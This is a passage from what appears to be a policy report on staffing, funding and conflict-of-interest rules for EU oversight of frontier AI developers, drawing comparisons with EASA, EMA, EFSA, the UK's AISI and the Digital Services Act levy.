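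The EU could make access a condition of selling the most capable models in Europe. The developer would agree to let the team examine its records and visit its labs, and the Commission could restrict the model if the developer broke the agreement. The team could do its most sensitive work on the developer's premises to protect trade secrets and model weights. Requiring this access would probably take new legislation, because the AI Office's current powers are designed for particular requests and evaluations, and the Act exempts some research.

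A developer could refuse and keep its model out of Europe. Meta did this with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about EU rules. Europe would then lose a useful product and still face the danger if the model escaped or somebody misused it from abroad. A threat to withdraw is less convincing from a company that needs European revenue to pay for its computing power, but it would matter in any negotiation, as would the risk of American tariffs.

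Cooperation with other governments would make refusal harder. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign the September statement, so the countries with the most important labs are not yet part of the effort. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on AI safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries in the same month. Supervisors of international banks already meet in "colleges", where each country's authority shares what it knows about the same bank. A college for each large AI developer could start with the EU, Canada and the UK, whose AISI already tests American models, and allow the United States to join later.

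## How agencies find and keep experts

Close supervision requires people who understand frontier models, and most of them could earn far more working for the developers. Among EU agencies, EASA employs its own experts, EMA borrows them from national authorities, and EFSA relies on outside scientists who serve part time.

Employing specialists directly looks like the most realistic option for frontier AI, because most national authorities have few experts to lend and part-time scientists cannot follow a developer from week to week. The AI Office has started doing this, but its two enforcement units had only 71 staff between them in summer 2026, and the new posts it has advertised begin with one-year contracts.

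### EASA: specialists on the payroll

EASA has roughly 800 staff, mostly in Cologne. They include structural engineers, software specialists and test pilots, many of whom came from manufacturers, airlines or national authorities. EU salaries compare reasonably well with what European aerospace companies pay engineers, so EASA can hire experienced people without special incentives.

When the agency opened in 2003, it had few engineers and paid national authorities to do much of the certification work. It took more of the work in-house as it hired more staff. An AI oversight body could also start with borrowed staff, provided it had the money and posts to replace them.

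EASA's workload depends on what manufacturers ask it to certify, and new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, require new specialists. The EU has not always let the agency hire enough staff to keep up. In the 2010s it told its agencies to cut 5% of their posts, and it applied the cut even to posts funded by industry fees.

Good in-house staff do not guarantee good scrutiny. EASA had engineers who could have understood MCAS in 2017, but they relied on the FAA.

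### EMA: experts on loan

EMA has roughly 900 staff, who mostly organise the assessments. National authorities employ the assessors who examine a company's dossier. Each member state nominates a member and an alternate to the committee for human medicines, and national authorities put forward other staff as experts. EMA pays the authority for each assessment, and the authority pays the assessors their normal salaries.

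This gives EMA access to far more specialists than it could employ, but EMA cannot decide how many assessors each country hires or how much they are paid. A few well-staffed authorities, such as those of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, lead a large share of the assessments. The British authority was another until Brexit, when EMA had to transfer responsibility for more than 370 medicines to other countries.

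To widen its pool of experts, EMA has let several countries form one assessment team since 2013. A small authority with one good statistician can contribute without assessing the whole dossier.

Brexit also forced EMA to move from London to Amsterdam in March 2019. Amsterdam had been one of its staff's preferred cities, but by August 2018 the agency still expected to lose about 30% of its staff. To protect its work on new medicines, it postponed guidelines and stopped publishing most companies' clinical trial reports until 2023, so outside researchers lost access to evidence for years. Assessments continued, partly because the assessors worked for national authorities and did not have to move. A network can therefore survive a crisis at headquarters better than a central staff can.

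### EFSA: scientists who serve part time

EFSA has more than 500 staff in Parma, who collect data and help draft its opinions. Panels of outside scientists adopt those opinions. EFSA advertises for panel members, ranks the applicants and appoints them for five years. Members keep their jobs at universities or public institutes. EFSA covers their travel and pays them a few hundred euros for each day of meetings, so their employers in effect pay for much of the work.

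EFSA's panels bring in people who still do research and whose careers do not depend on the agency. But reading long dossiers takes time from that research, and employers have become less willing to release staff for it. Rules on industry ties exclude some of the remaining candidates. In 2018 the Commission reported that six countries supplied about two-thirds of the panel members, and that the United Kingdom, which was about to leave the EU, supplied around a fifth of national experts. EFSA has responded by giving more preparatory work to its own staff and to national institutes under contract.

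The AI Office's Scientific Panel resembles this model. Its members can judge whether a testing method is sound or whether an alarming result deserves attention, but they could not also read a developer's incident logs every week.

### What the EU pays, and for how long

The EU sets salaries by grade for all its institutions, so the AI Office cannot simply offer more to a candidate it badly needs. Permanent officials normally enter through a general competition. Many specialists instead join as contract staff, which is faster but offers less job security.

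The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published in July, advertises about 40 contract posts for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals in 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's standard tests for contract staff. These tests are designed for general administrators, so a researcher who is good at finding hidden dangers in a model might reasonably question having to pass them first.

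The six-year limit applies to this type of contract in the Commission, but EU agencies can give their contract staff indefinite contracts after renewals. A separate AI agency could therefore keep a good evaluator for much longer without a general competition. Supporters of such an agency mostly write about political independence, and they could emphasize this practical advantage more.

Pay is a bigger obstacle. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent AI Office job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more. An evaluator at the top of the Office's range would earn less than an eighth of that. EU staff pay little tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad, but neither closes the gap.

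Some people accept the lower pay. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and the Office has also hired from Google and AISI. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the Office had lost candidates to other jobs because hiring took months.

Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May despite dozens of applications. It remained empty in September, when the safety unit also lacked a permanent head.

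Nationality further narrows the pool of candidates. The Commission can hire non-EU citizens under certain conditions, and in 2023 it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton for a senior competition post. She withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron. Recruiters also feel pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires it.

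The Commission is reviewing how its civil service works and expects final recommendations by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The review would be a good opportunity to create a better-paid category of technical specialist, with longer contracts and no general test.

### How the UK institute recruits

AISI has competed more successfully for the same people. Britain gave it an initial £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Within three months of its launch in 2023, it had hired people with over 50 years' combined experience at frontier labs, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

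In 2025, AISI advertised jobs for technical researchers with total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining a civil service salary with an allowance for technical talent. The top figure is about $195,000, which is some 60% more than the AI Office's maximum but only about a fifth of $1 million. AISI has recruited well without coming close to industry pay.

AISI's other advantages probably matter a good deal. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and London already has a large community of AI researchers. The government also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up inside government. Later recruits could also work with Geoffrey Irving, a well-known scientist who left Google DeepMind to join.

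The comparison makes AISI look slightly better than it should, because AISI has no AI law to enforce. Its researchers can spend their time studying models, whereas some of the AI Office's specialists will have to prepare cases that can hold up in court. The Office could make its posts more attractive by giving evaluators time for research and letting them publish results that do not reveal secrets. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, which gives it a reason to ask what AISI offered them.

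### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published figures for the Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different people.

| Date | Staff | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office; about 30 worked on the AI Act |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office; over 40 worked in the safety unit |
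| Late July 2026 | 36 | Evaluation unit |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit and compliance unit |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit |

The first row comes from an article by Axel Voss, a German MEP who wanted more than 200 people working on the AI Act. The Commission had said in May 2024 that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office reached that size nearly two years later than planned.

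The figure for spring 2026 comes from Henna Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the Parliament. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total of 140 also includes people who promote research and innovation and will never examine a developer's safety case.

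Stan's July figure of 36 appears to be for the same safety unit. It fits with the combined figure of 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which would leave 35 people for compliance. The Commission has not explained the drop from over 40. People may have left, or one count may have included temporary staff and national officials on secondment. By late September the *New York Times* was again reporting about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

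Announcements of new staff can also refer to people who have not yet been hired. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the Office planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision. On 31 July 2026, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the Office was expanding by 38. These are probably the posts in the July advertisement, which had a deadline of 8 September and covers jobs in 2027. If so, the 38 had not been hired when enforcement began.

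### Help from contractors and other EU bodies

The Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, split into lots on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A contractor can supply a virologist whom the Office could not employ full time. But the Office's staff still have to write the instructions and recognise poor work. Some contractors may also want business from developers. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the Office's own staff.

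The JRC, the Commission's science service, employs researchers who study algorithms and has worked on questions such as when a modified model should count as a new one. Its scientists already work for the Commission, so using them raises fewer confidentiality problems than hiring a contractor. They are useful for developing methods, but they also serve the rest of the Commission.

ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in the spring, before the Office could legally demand access. ENISA's testing gives the Office skilled help with cyberattacks, one of the gravest risks. It helps less with the risks of biological weapons or manipulation. An agency that tests models at a developer's invitation may also hesitate to embarrass that developer.

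In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of developers and non-European bodies. Relying on AISI's results would not meet that aim.

### Estimating how many people it needs

Stein and colleagues made a rough estimate in 2024 by looking at American regulators. They took the number of staff each regulator used for audits and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The calculation is:

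staff needed = regulator's staff × ($25 billion ÷ size of the regulated industry)

| Regulated activity | Regulator's audit staff | Multiplier | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | ⅓ to ½ | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 1/12 to 1/6 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | About 31 to 50 | 1,250–2,000 |

The multipliers follow from the published results. Those results imply an aviation industry of $50–75 billion, which gives a lower estimate of 1,800 × 25 ÷ 75 = 600 and a higher one of 1,800 × 25 ÷ 50 = 900. They imply a medical device industry of $150–300 billion, which gives estimates of 1,200 × 25 ÷ 300 = 100 and 1,200 × 25 ÷ 150 = 200.

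The nuclear row shows the problem with scaling staff in proportion to revenue. The estimate rises from 40 people to as many as 2,000 because the method assumes that an industry 50 times larger needs 50 times as many auditors. Staff needs depend more on the number of developers, models and risks. If a developer doubles its sales of the same model, the regulator does not have twice as much to test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may not match the demand for audits and call their figures a first, simplistic estimate.

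The industry has also outgrown $25 billion. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a headline in EconoTimes. Doubling that gives $32.6 billion for the year, although this is one company's total revenue and not the size of the American industry. Using that figure in the formula raises the aviation estimate to about 780–1,170 and the medical device estimate to 130–260. Using the whole industry's revenue would raise them much further, even though the number of frontier developers has not grown nearly as fast.

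Existing staff numbers do not show how many people a regulator needs. The FAA missed the danger of MCAS with a workforce of about 1,800, which does not include the Boeing employees who checked designs on its behalf. An AI regulator that relied less on developers to check their own work would need more people to do the same job.

A better way to estimate staffing is to start with the number of people needed for testing. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. The AI Office concentrates on four threats: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At that upper figure, testing one model for all four would take 48 people. If each round of tests took six weeks, they could cover about eight models a year. Adding the 40 people for permanent teams at five developers brings the total to 88, before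 counting inspectors, lawyers or managers.

This too is only a rough guide, but it makes the medical device range of 100–200 look more plausible than the aviation one. Pour Demain's recommendation of 160 is also within that range. The two enforcement units would have about 110 people if the Commission filled every new post and nobody left, but some would be lawyers and paralegals, and others would work on deepfakes and chatbots.

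### Whether AI tools can do some of the work

AI tools could reduce the number of staff needed. A model can run thousands of test conversations, search incident logs for patterns and compare a developer's latest safety report with the last one, work that would otherwise occupy many junior staff. But AI tools cannot take responsibility for a decision to withdraw a product, and the official who signs it has to understand the evidence well enough to defend the decision in court.

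The best models the Office could use come from the companies it supervises. A model's reviews might be biased in favor of its own developer, and sending confidential files to one developer's servers could expose another's secrets. The Office could run a model on its own computers and check a sample of its findings by hand, but it would need engineers to do that.

The Commission's procedures may delay even simple tools. The outside group advising on its civil service wants two or three departments to test AI tools outside the normal procurement and compliance timelines, but only by the end of 2027. The AI Office should be one of those departments.

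Developers have the same AI tools and more computing power. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra, whose article Uuk cites, writes that Anthropic has handed a growing share of its development work to AI. If that lets developers produce more models and change each one more often, supervisors will have more to check. AI tools may then help the Office keep up, but not reduce the number of people it needs.

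### Whether a national network could work

EMA's network relies on national authorities that had assessed medicines for decades before EMA opened. Frontier AI has no authorities with comparable experience. The EU trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, but frontier development happens mostly elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026).

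The AI Act gives countries little reason to hire frontier specialists, because their national authorities would have no general-purpose models of their own to supervise. Many countries are still organising their supervision of AI systems. France plans to divide it among 14 bodies, while Poland has chosen a single new one, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

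A full network on EMA's pattern would therefore give a vote to many countries that lack expertise, in fact to most of them. A smaller network could work, since France set up a national institute for AI evaluation in 2025 that brings together existing public laboratories, and a few other countries have strong universities or cybersecurity agencies. The AI Office could form joint teams from these institutions, as EMA does, and pay for their work. It should not let a country lead the evaluation of its own national developer, which would often rule out France as the lead for Mistral.

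A small network would also let specialists live where they want. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that in-demand European AI experts tend to choose cities such as Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels, if they do not leave for the United States. The Office could open a laboratory in one of those cities and staff it with its own employees. That would probably attract more good evaluators than asking 27 governments to nominate them.

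## Agencies funded by the industries they oversee

More evaluators and a second laboratory would need steady funding. The EU could charge AI developers for their supervision, as it charges drug companies and banks, or keep paying for the AI Office from its general budget.

There is only weak evidence that industry fees make regulators more lenient, and stronger evidence that the deadlines sometimes attached to those fees cause harm. The design of the fee matters a good deal, and a yearly levy on all developers, fixed by law and supplemented with public money, would probably suit frontier AI best. The EU already charges a similar levy under the Digital Services Act, but the levy's current rules would let OpenAI and Anthropic pay nothing.

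### Three ways to pay a regulator

The six bodies compared in this report get anywhere from none to all of their funding from fees. The shares below are approximate for the mid-2020s and change slightly each year.

| Body | Share of income from fees | Main kind of fee | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | About 90% | Per application, plus yearly fees for medicines on sale | EU budget |
| EASA | 60–65% | Per certification project, plus yearly fees for approved companies | Mostly EU budget |
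| ECHA | About 30% | Per registration or application | EU budget |
| ESMA | About a third | Yearly levy on the firms it supervises directly | National authorities and EU budget |
| EFSA | None | None | EU budget |
| ECB banking supervision | 100% | Yearly levy on banks | None |

A drug company pays EMA several hundred thousand euros to assess a new medicine. It owes the money even if EMA recommends refusal, so EMA gains nothing directly by recommending approval. But EMA may still want to keep its regular applicants happy, because they will apply again.

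A fee per application is most dangerous when the applicant also chooses who receives it. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug across the EU has to use the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whereas the breast implant maker PIP could have replaced its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, with another.

A levy weakens the link between a regulator's income and its decisions. The ECB works out what banking supervision will cost and divides it among the banks according to their size and risk. A bank that resents its supervisors still has to pay, and the ECB earns no more by approving the bank's plans. A levy can still make a regulator cautious about driving a large contributor out of the market, but the other banks would then cover that contributor's share.

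Funding an agency from the general budget makes it financially dependent on politicians instead of industry. The Parliament and the Council can cut the budget of a regulator they dislike without changing its legal powers, and companies can lobby for the cut. Fees don't fully prevent this, since the EU has cut fee-funded posts at EASA.

ECHA's problem was instead unstable income. Companies pay once to register a chemical, so its fee income peaked around the registration deadlines of 2010, 2013 and 2018. For several years, fees and reserves covered nearly all its work on REACH. Fee income fell after the last deadline, just as the Commission was about to make ECHA check far more dossiers, and the EU budget had to make up the difference.

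A fee for each new AI model could cause similar trouble. It would also reduce the regulator's income whenever the regulator delayed a dangerous release or persuaded developers to slow down, which is when it would have the most to examine.

### Whether fees change decisions

Most of the research concerns the FDA. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid it fees in return for commitments to meet review deadlines, and the FDA renegotiates the terms with industry every five years. Reviews became much faster, and *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found no significant change in the share of new drugs later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons.

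Other studies are less reassuring. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but still found a link. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) associated faster reviews with more reports of serious side effects.

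These findings are stronger evidence against tight deadlines than against fees. The FDA got the fees and the deadlines in the same deal, so researchers cannot easily separate their effects. Extra reviewers would presumably have made the FDA faster whoever paid them. But such a deal is still risky, because an agency that must negotiate its next five years of income with industry gives industry a say in how it works.

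The evidence on EU agencies is much thinner. Abraham and Lewis (2000) interviewed regulators and company staff for *Regulating Medicines in Europe* and found that national medicines authorities competed for fees by offering fast assessments, under a procedure that let companies choose which country assessed their drug first. This supports the point about choice, but the interviews could not show whether the authorities approved worse drugs.

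The best clue about EMA itself comes from comparing it with the FDA. Demasi's investigation *From FDA to MHRA* (2022) put industry's share of funding at 89% for EMA and 65% for the FDA's work on drugs. If fees made regulators lenient, EMA should be more lenient than the FDA. Yet in Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' small comparison of cancer drugs, EMA was stricter on a few of them. The two agencies differ in many other ways, so this cannot rule out an effect of fees, but it suggests that other factors matter more.

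Other cases also suggest that fees are not the only reason a regulator may favor the industry it oversees. EFSA takes no fees, but critics still accused it of being too close to the pesticide industry. The ECB was lenient with the riskiest banks it supervised, even though none of them could withhold its levy. The clearest evidence that payment can bias a checker comes from Gujarat, where factories both chose and paid their private auditors.

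### The levy on large online platforms

The EU's most relevant model for AI is the fee under the Digital Services Act. Since 2023 the Commission has charged the largest online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year.
2. It divides that sum among the services in proportion to their monthly users in the EU, adjusted for how much of the year the rules applied to them.
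3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of the worldwide net income of its whole corporate group in the previous year.
4. It shares whatever the cap removes among the companies still below their own caps, and repeats this until nothing is left to share.

The cap is meant to reflect ability to pay, so a company that made a loss owes nothing. This had odd results in the first year, when the Commission needed €45.2 million. Under preliminary figures, X and Amazon would pay none of it, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). Amazon had reported a loss for 2022 on revenue of $514 billion. Alphabet and Meta together would pay about €31 million, more than two-thirds of the total.

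Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that loss-making companies escape the fee even if they have more users or make more work for the regulator, as Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports. The criticism is fair, though both companies had an obvious interest in making it. X was not cheap to supervise. In December 2025 it received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, which at least shows that the Commission does not go easy on companies that pay little in fees.

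The levy has worked well as a source of money. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every company paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The money is earmarked for supervision. It paid for about 138 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 81 the year before, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The AI Office's two enforcement units had just over half as many staff when their powers began.

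Even with the money available, the Commission recruited later than planned and spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had raised for 2025. It will deduct the €15.7 million surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027.

The EU does not always impose such levies. The Commission has no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*, although that law also covers some of the world's richest companies.

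### What Meta and TikTok won in court

Both companies challenged their 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them on procedural grounds. The Commission had counted users with its own method, based on data from two outside firms, and had attached the method to each company's bill. The court held in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, and the Parliament or the Council can block it.

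The Commission won some important points, including one on how to count users. TikTok had argued that the fee should be based on the platforms' own user figures, but the General Court accepted that the Commission could apply one common method to all of them, since the platforms counted differently and some kept their data confidential. If a supervisor had to accept each company's own number, every company would have a reason to report a low one.

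TikTok had also challenged the rules on the profit cap, but the judges did not rule on that complaint because they had already found a reason to annul the decision.

The companies did not get their money back straight away either. The General Court's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both cases, explains that the annulled fees stay in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission can replace them lawfully. The judges were concerned that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to supervise the platforms. A regulator funded entirely by a levy runs this risk whenever a company sues.

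The Commission appealed both rulings, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fee were pending. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newest cases challenge the use of group-wide profits as well as the user counts, so the courts may have to decide whether the cap is lawful.

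### What a loss-making AI developer would pay

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with the extra duties applying by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's first substantial fee would therefore probably come in 2027 and depend on its results for 2026. The fee would fund the supervision of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Office's work on models.

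OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents seen by the newsletter Where's Your Ed At (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*). TechSpot calls that net figure somewhat misleading and gives an operating loss of $20.9 billion. On either figure, OpenAI would pay no fee under such a cap. Anthropic would also pay nothing, because its stock market prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

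Suppose the EU copied these rules to fund an AI oversight body. Platform supervision cost about €309,000 per full-time equivalent in 2025, including contractors and IT. At that rate, the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends would cost about €50 million a year. Imagine three developers. A is an independent AI company making a large loss, B belongs to a very profitable advertising group, and C is a smaller firm making a modest profit.

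| Developer | Share of users | Fee before cap | Group profit | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €25 million | None (loss) | €0 | €0 |
| B | 40% | €20 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €49 million |
| C | 10% | €5 million | €2 billion | €1 million | €1 million |

The cap removes A's €25 million fee and €4 million of C's. B has to cover that €29 million, so it pays 98% of the total even though A has more users. If B's profit fell to €60 billion, its cap would drop to €30 million. The three developers would then pay €31 million, leaving the body €19 million short with no other developer to charge. The platform levy avoids this because it covers about two dozen services, several of them owned by very profitable groups.

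A's exemption is also hard to justify by ability to pay. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, and the entire €50 million would be less than 0.2% of that. Frontier developers make losses because investors are funding very fast growth, which is, if anything, a reason to supervise them more closely.

### A levy for a handful of developers

A fee per model or per evaluation would work badly for frontier AI, because developers would have a financial reason to resist extra tests and the body's income would depend on their release schedules. It seems sensible, however, to charge a developer when its faulty or incomplete evidence forces the body to repeat work, as long as the money goes to the EU budget and not to the evaluators.

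A yearly levy on every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk would be steadier, but legislators would have to base it on something better than profit. ESMA bases its fees for credit rating agencies on turnover, which, unlike profit, does not shrink when a fast-growing company spends heavily. With a cap of 0.05% of revenue, the EU could charge Anthropic up to about $8 million, based on the revenue in its prospectus.

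Revenue is also a flawed basis for the levy. Google builds its models into search and other products, so it is hard to measure how much revenue they bring in. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn almost nothing from it, even if the model needs a great deal of scrutiny. Part of the levy should therefore be a fixed sum for each provider. This would also reflect the cost of some tests, since testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs about the same however many people use it. Smaller developers would need a discount, because the fixed sum would otherwise favour the largest companies.

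The levy would have few contributors, so losing one could leave a large gap. If one of five equal contributors left the European market, the levy would lose a fifth of its revenue, and the remaining four would each owe 25% more to replace it. Developers could use the threat of leaving in negotiations, and officials might hesitate to restrict the model of a company that paid for a large part of their office. The EU budget should pay for the permanent evaluators and lawyers, so that the body could survive a withdrawal or a lost court case. The levy could then cover costs that grow with the industry, such as computing power, outside specialists and inspections.

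The people who supervise a developer should have no part in setting its fee. Legislators could put the fee formula in the law itself and leave only technical details to a delegated act. This would also avoid the mistake that led the Commission to lose the Meta and TikTok cases. If the body published what it raised and spent, developers could challenge waste without bargaining over how they are supervised. Some developers would probably still sue, as Meta and TikTok did, so the body would need a financial reserve.

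The AI Act contains no such levy, so the Parliament and the Council would have to add one. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took about a year after the law entered into force to send its first bills, and the general budget covered much of the cost until the money arrived.

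## Conflicts of interest and moves between agency and industry

Public funding would protect an oversight body's budget from developers, but its experts could still own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. EU agencies have two decades of experience with such conflicts of interest. They mostly tightened their rules after scandals, and stricter rules have made good experts harder to find.

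EU agencies missed or mishandled many experts' ties to industry, but there is hardly any proof that a tie changed a decision. Rules are still worthwhile, because nobody can work out afterwards what an expert would have decided without the tie. For frontier AI, the rules should be strictest on current financial interests and more lenient on past jobs, since AI companies employ so many of the people who know how to test models.

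### The 2012 audit

In 2011, after press reports about several agencies, the European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors to examine how agencies handled conflicts of interest. The auditors chose EASA, ECHA, EFSA and EMA because their work directly affects people's health and safety. In *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012), they concluded that none of the four managed conflicts adequately, although EMA and EFSA had the most advanced rules.

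EASA had no general policy of its own on conflicts of interest and did not regularly collect declarations of interest. ECHA collected them from new staff but kept them in sealed envelopes, and nobody reviewed them. When the auditors opened some, they found a senior official who rented an apartment to a company with many applications at ECHA. Another had worked for a large company whose applications his unit now handled.

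EMA had clearer criteria but did not always apply them. It concluded that one committee member's private interests disqualified him, yet he kept attending meetings and the Commission reappointed him for three years. His next declaration omitted those interests. EMA's rules also allowed an expert with a current grant from a drug company to lead the assessment of that company's medicine.

At EFSA, most members of one scientific body had promoted a concept before reviewing it, and the agency saw no conflict of interest. No money was involved, so a rule about payments would not have prevented this.

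EASA and EMA also passed work to national authorities without checking how those authorities handled conflicts of interest. The AI Office could easily repeat this mistake with its contractors.

The auditors studied the procedures in place in October 2011. They did not judge individual cases, and they accepted that some conflicts are inevitable where expertise is scarce and industry competes for the same people. The European Medicines Agency responded by listing changes it had made. It now restricted experts whose household members had interests in drug companies, and published every expert's declaration with a risk level. Experts with serious conflicts could serve only as "expert witnesses", who provide information and answer questions. A procedure for experts who broke the rules had taken effect in April 2012.

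### Parliament withholds its approval

Every year the Parliament decides whether to approve how each agency spent its budget. Refusal embarrasses the agency's director but does not take money away. On 10 May 2012 the Parliament postponed approval of the 2010 accounts of EMA, EFSA and the European Environment Agency, according to Agence Europe's *No 2010 spending discharge for three agencies* (2012).

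The vote on EMA was 340 to 268. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* file on EMA, members objected to the agency accepting experts' declarations without verifying them and criticised its former director's move into consultancy.

The vote on EFSA was much closer, 321 to 306. According to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* file on EFSA, one complaint concerned the head of its genetically modified organisms unit, who had joined a biotechnology company in 2008, less than two months after leaving the agency. The European Ombudsman had found that EFSA did not assess the move thoroughly.

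The other main complaint concerned Diána Bánáti, who chaired EFSA's management board. In April 2010 she joined the European board of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food and chemical companies fund. According to *Conflicts of interest at the EFSA* (2013), she did not publicly report this before her re-election to EFSA's board later that year. She gave up the ILSI post after criticism. On 9 May 2012, the day before the Parliament's vote, she resigned from EFSA to return to ILSI, as Agence Europe's *Conflicts of interest* (2012) reports.

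EMA and EFSA supplied more information, and the Parliament approved their accounts that October. The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* decision on EFSA welcomed a compulsory ethics session for the agency's board. Agence Europe's *European Environment Agency's spending criticised* reports that the budgetary control committee voted 16 to 12 to recommend refusing approval of the Environment Agency's accounts.

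The Parliament could not put the same pressure on the AI Office, because the Office's spending is part of the Commission's accounts. A separate AI agency would have its own accounts and a director whom the Parliament could hold responsible for them.

### How many EFSA experts had industry ties

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 59% of the experts on EFSA's scientific panels had a financial conflict of interest in 2013, and that 46% of 211 experts had one in 2017.

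*Recruitment Errors* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2017) checked every interest that the experts had declared. It counted a direct conflict if an expert or the expert's research team had received money from a regulated company in the past five years, or if the expert had owned shares in one. It counted an indirect conflict if the expert held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies.

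By this method, 26.5% of the experts had a direct conflict, 30.3% had an indirect one and 10.9% had both, so 45.9% had at least one kind of conflict (26.5 + 30.3 − 10.9). The group first published the overlap as 16% but soon corrected it.

EFSA did not dispute the ties, but it disagreed about which ones mattered. EFSA (2013) explained that it compared an expert's interests with the work of the particular panel. A member of the animal welfare panel could therefore do company-funded research on human nutrition, but no one employed by industry could join any panel. In 2017 the agency added that the campaigners' approach would exclude people from several respected research institutes, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

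EFSA's objection about the institutes was reasonable. The campaigners counted employees of Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation, because at least 35% of its funding came from the private sector, but a Fraunhofer scientist may never deal with those clients. However, EFSA's own test was too lenient. The vice-chair of its pesticides panel was receiving research money from the pesticide industry's European lobby group, which the rules allowed because EFSA considered research funding only if it exceeded 25% of the research budget that an expert managed.

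The 2017 count also suggests that EFSA gave little weight to industry ties when it reappointed experts. Just over half the experts had served in the previous term, and 59% of those had a conflict in 2013, the same proportion as among all panel members that year.

### Two directors who left for industry

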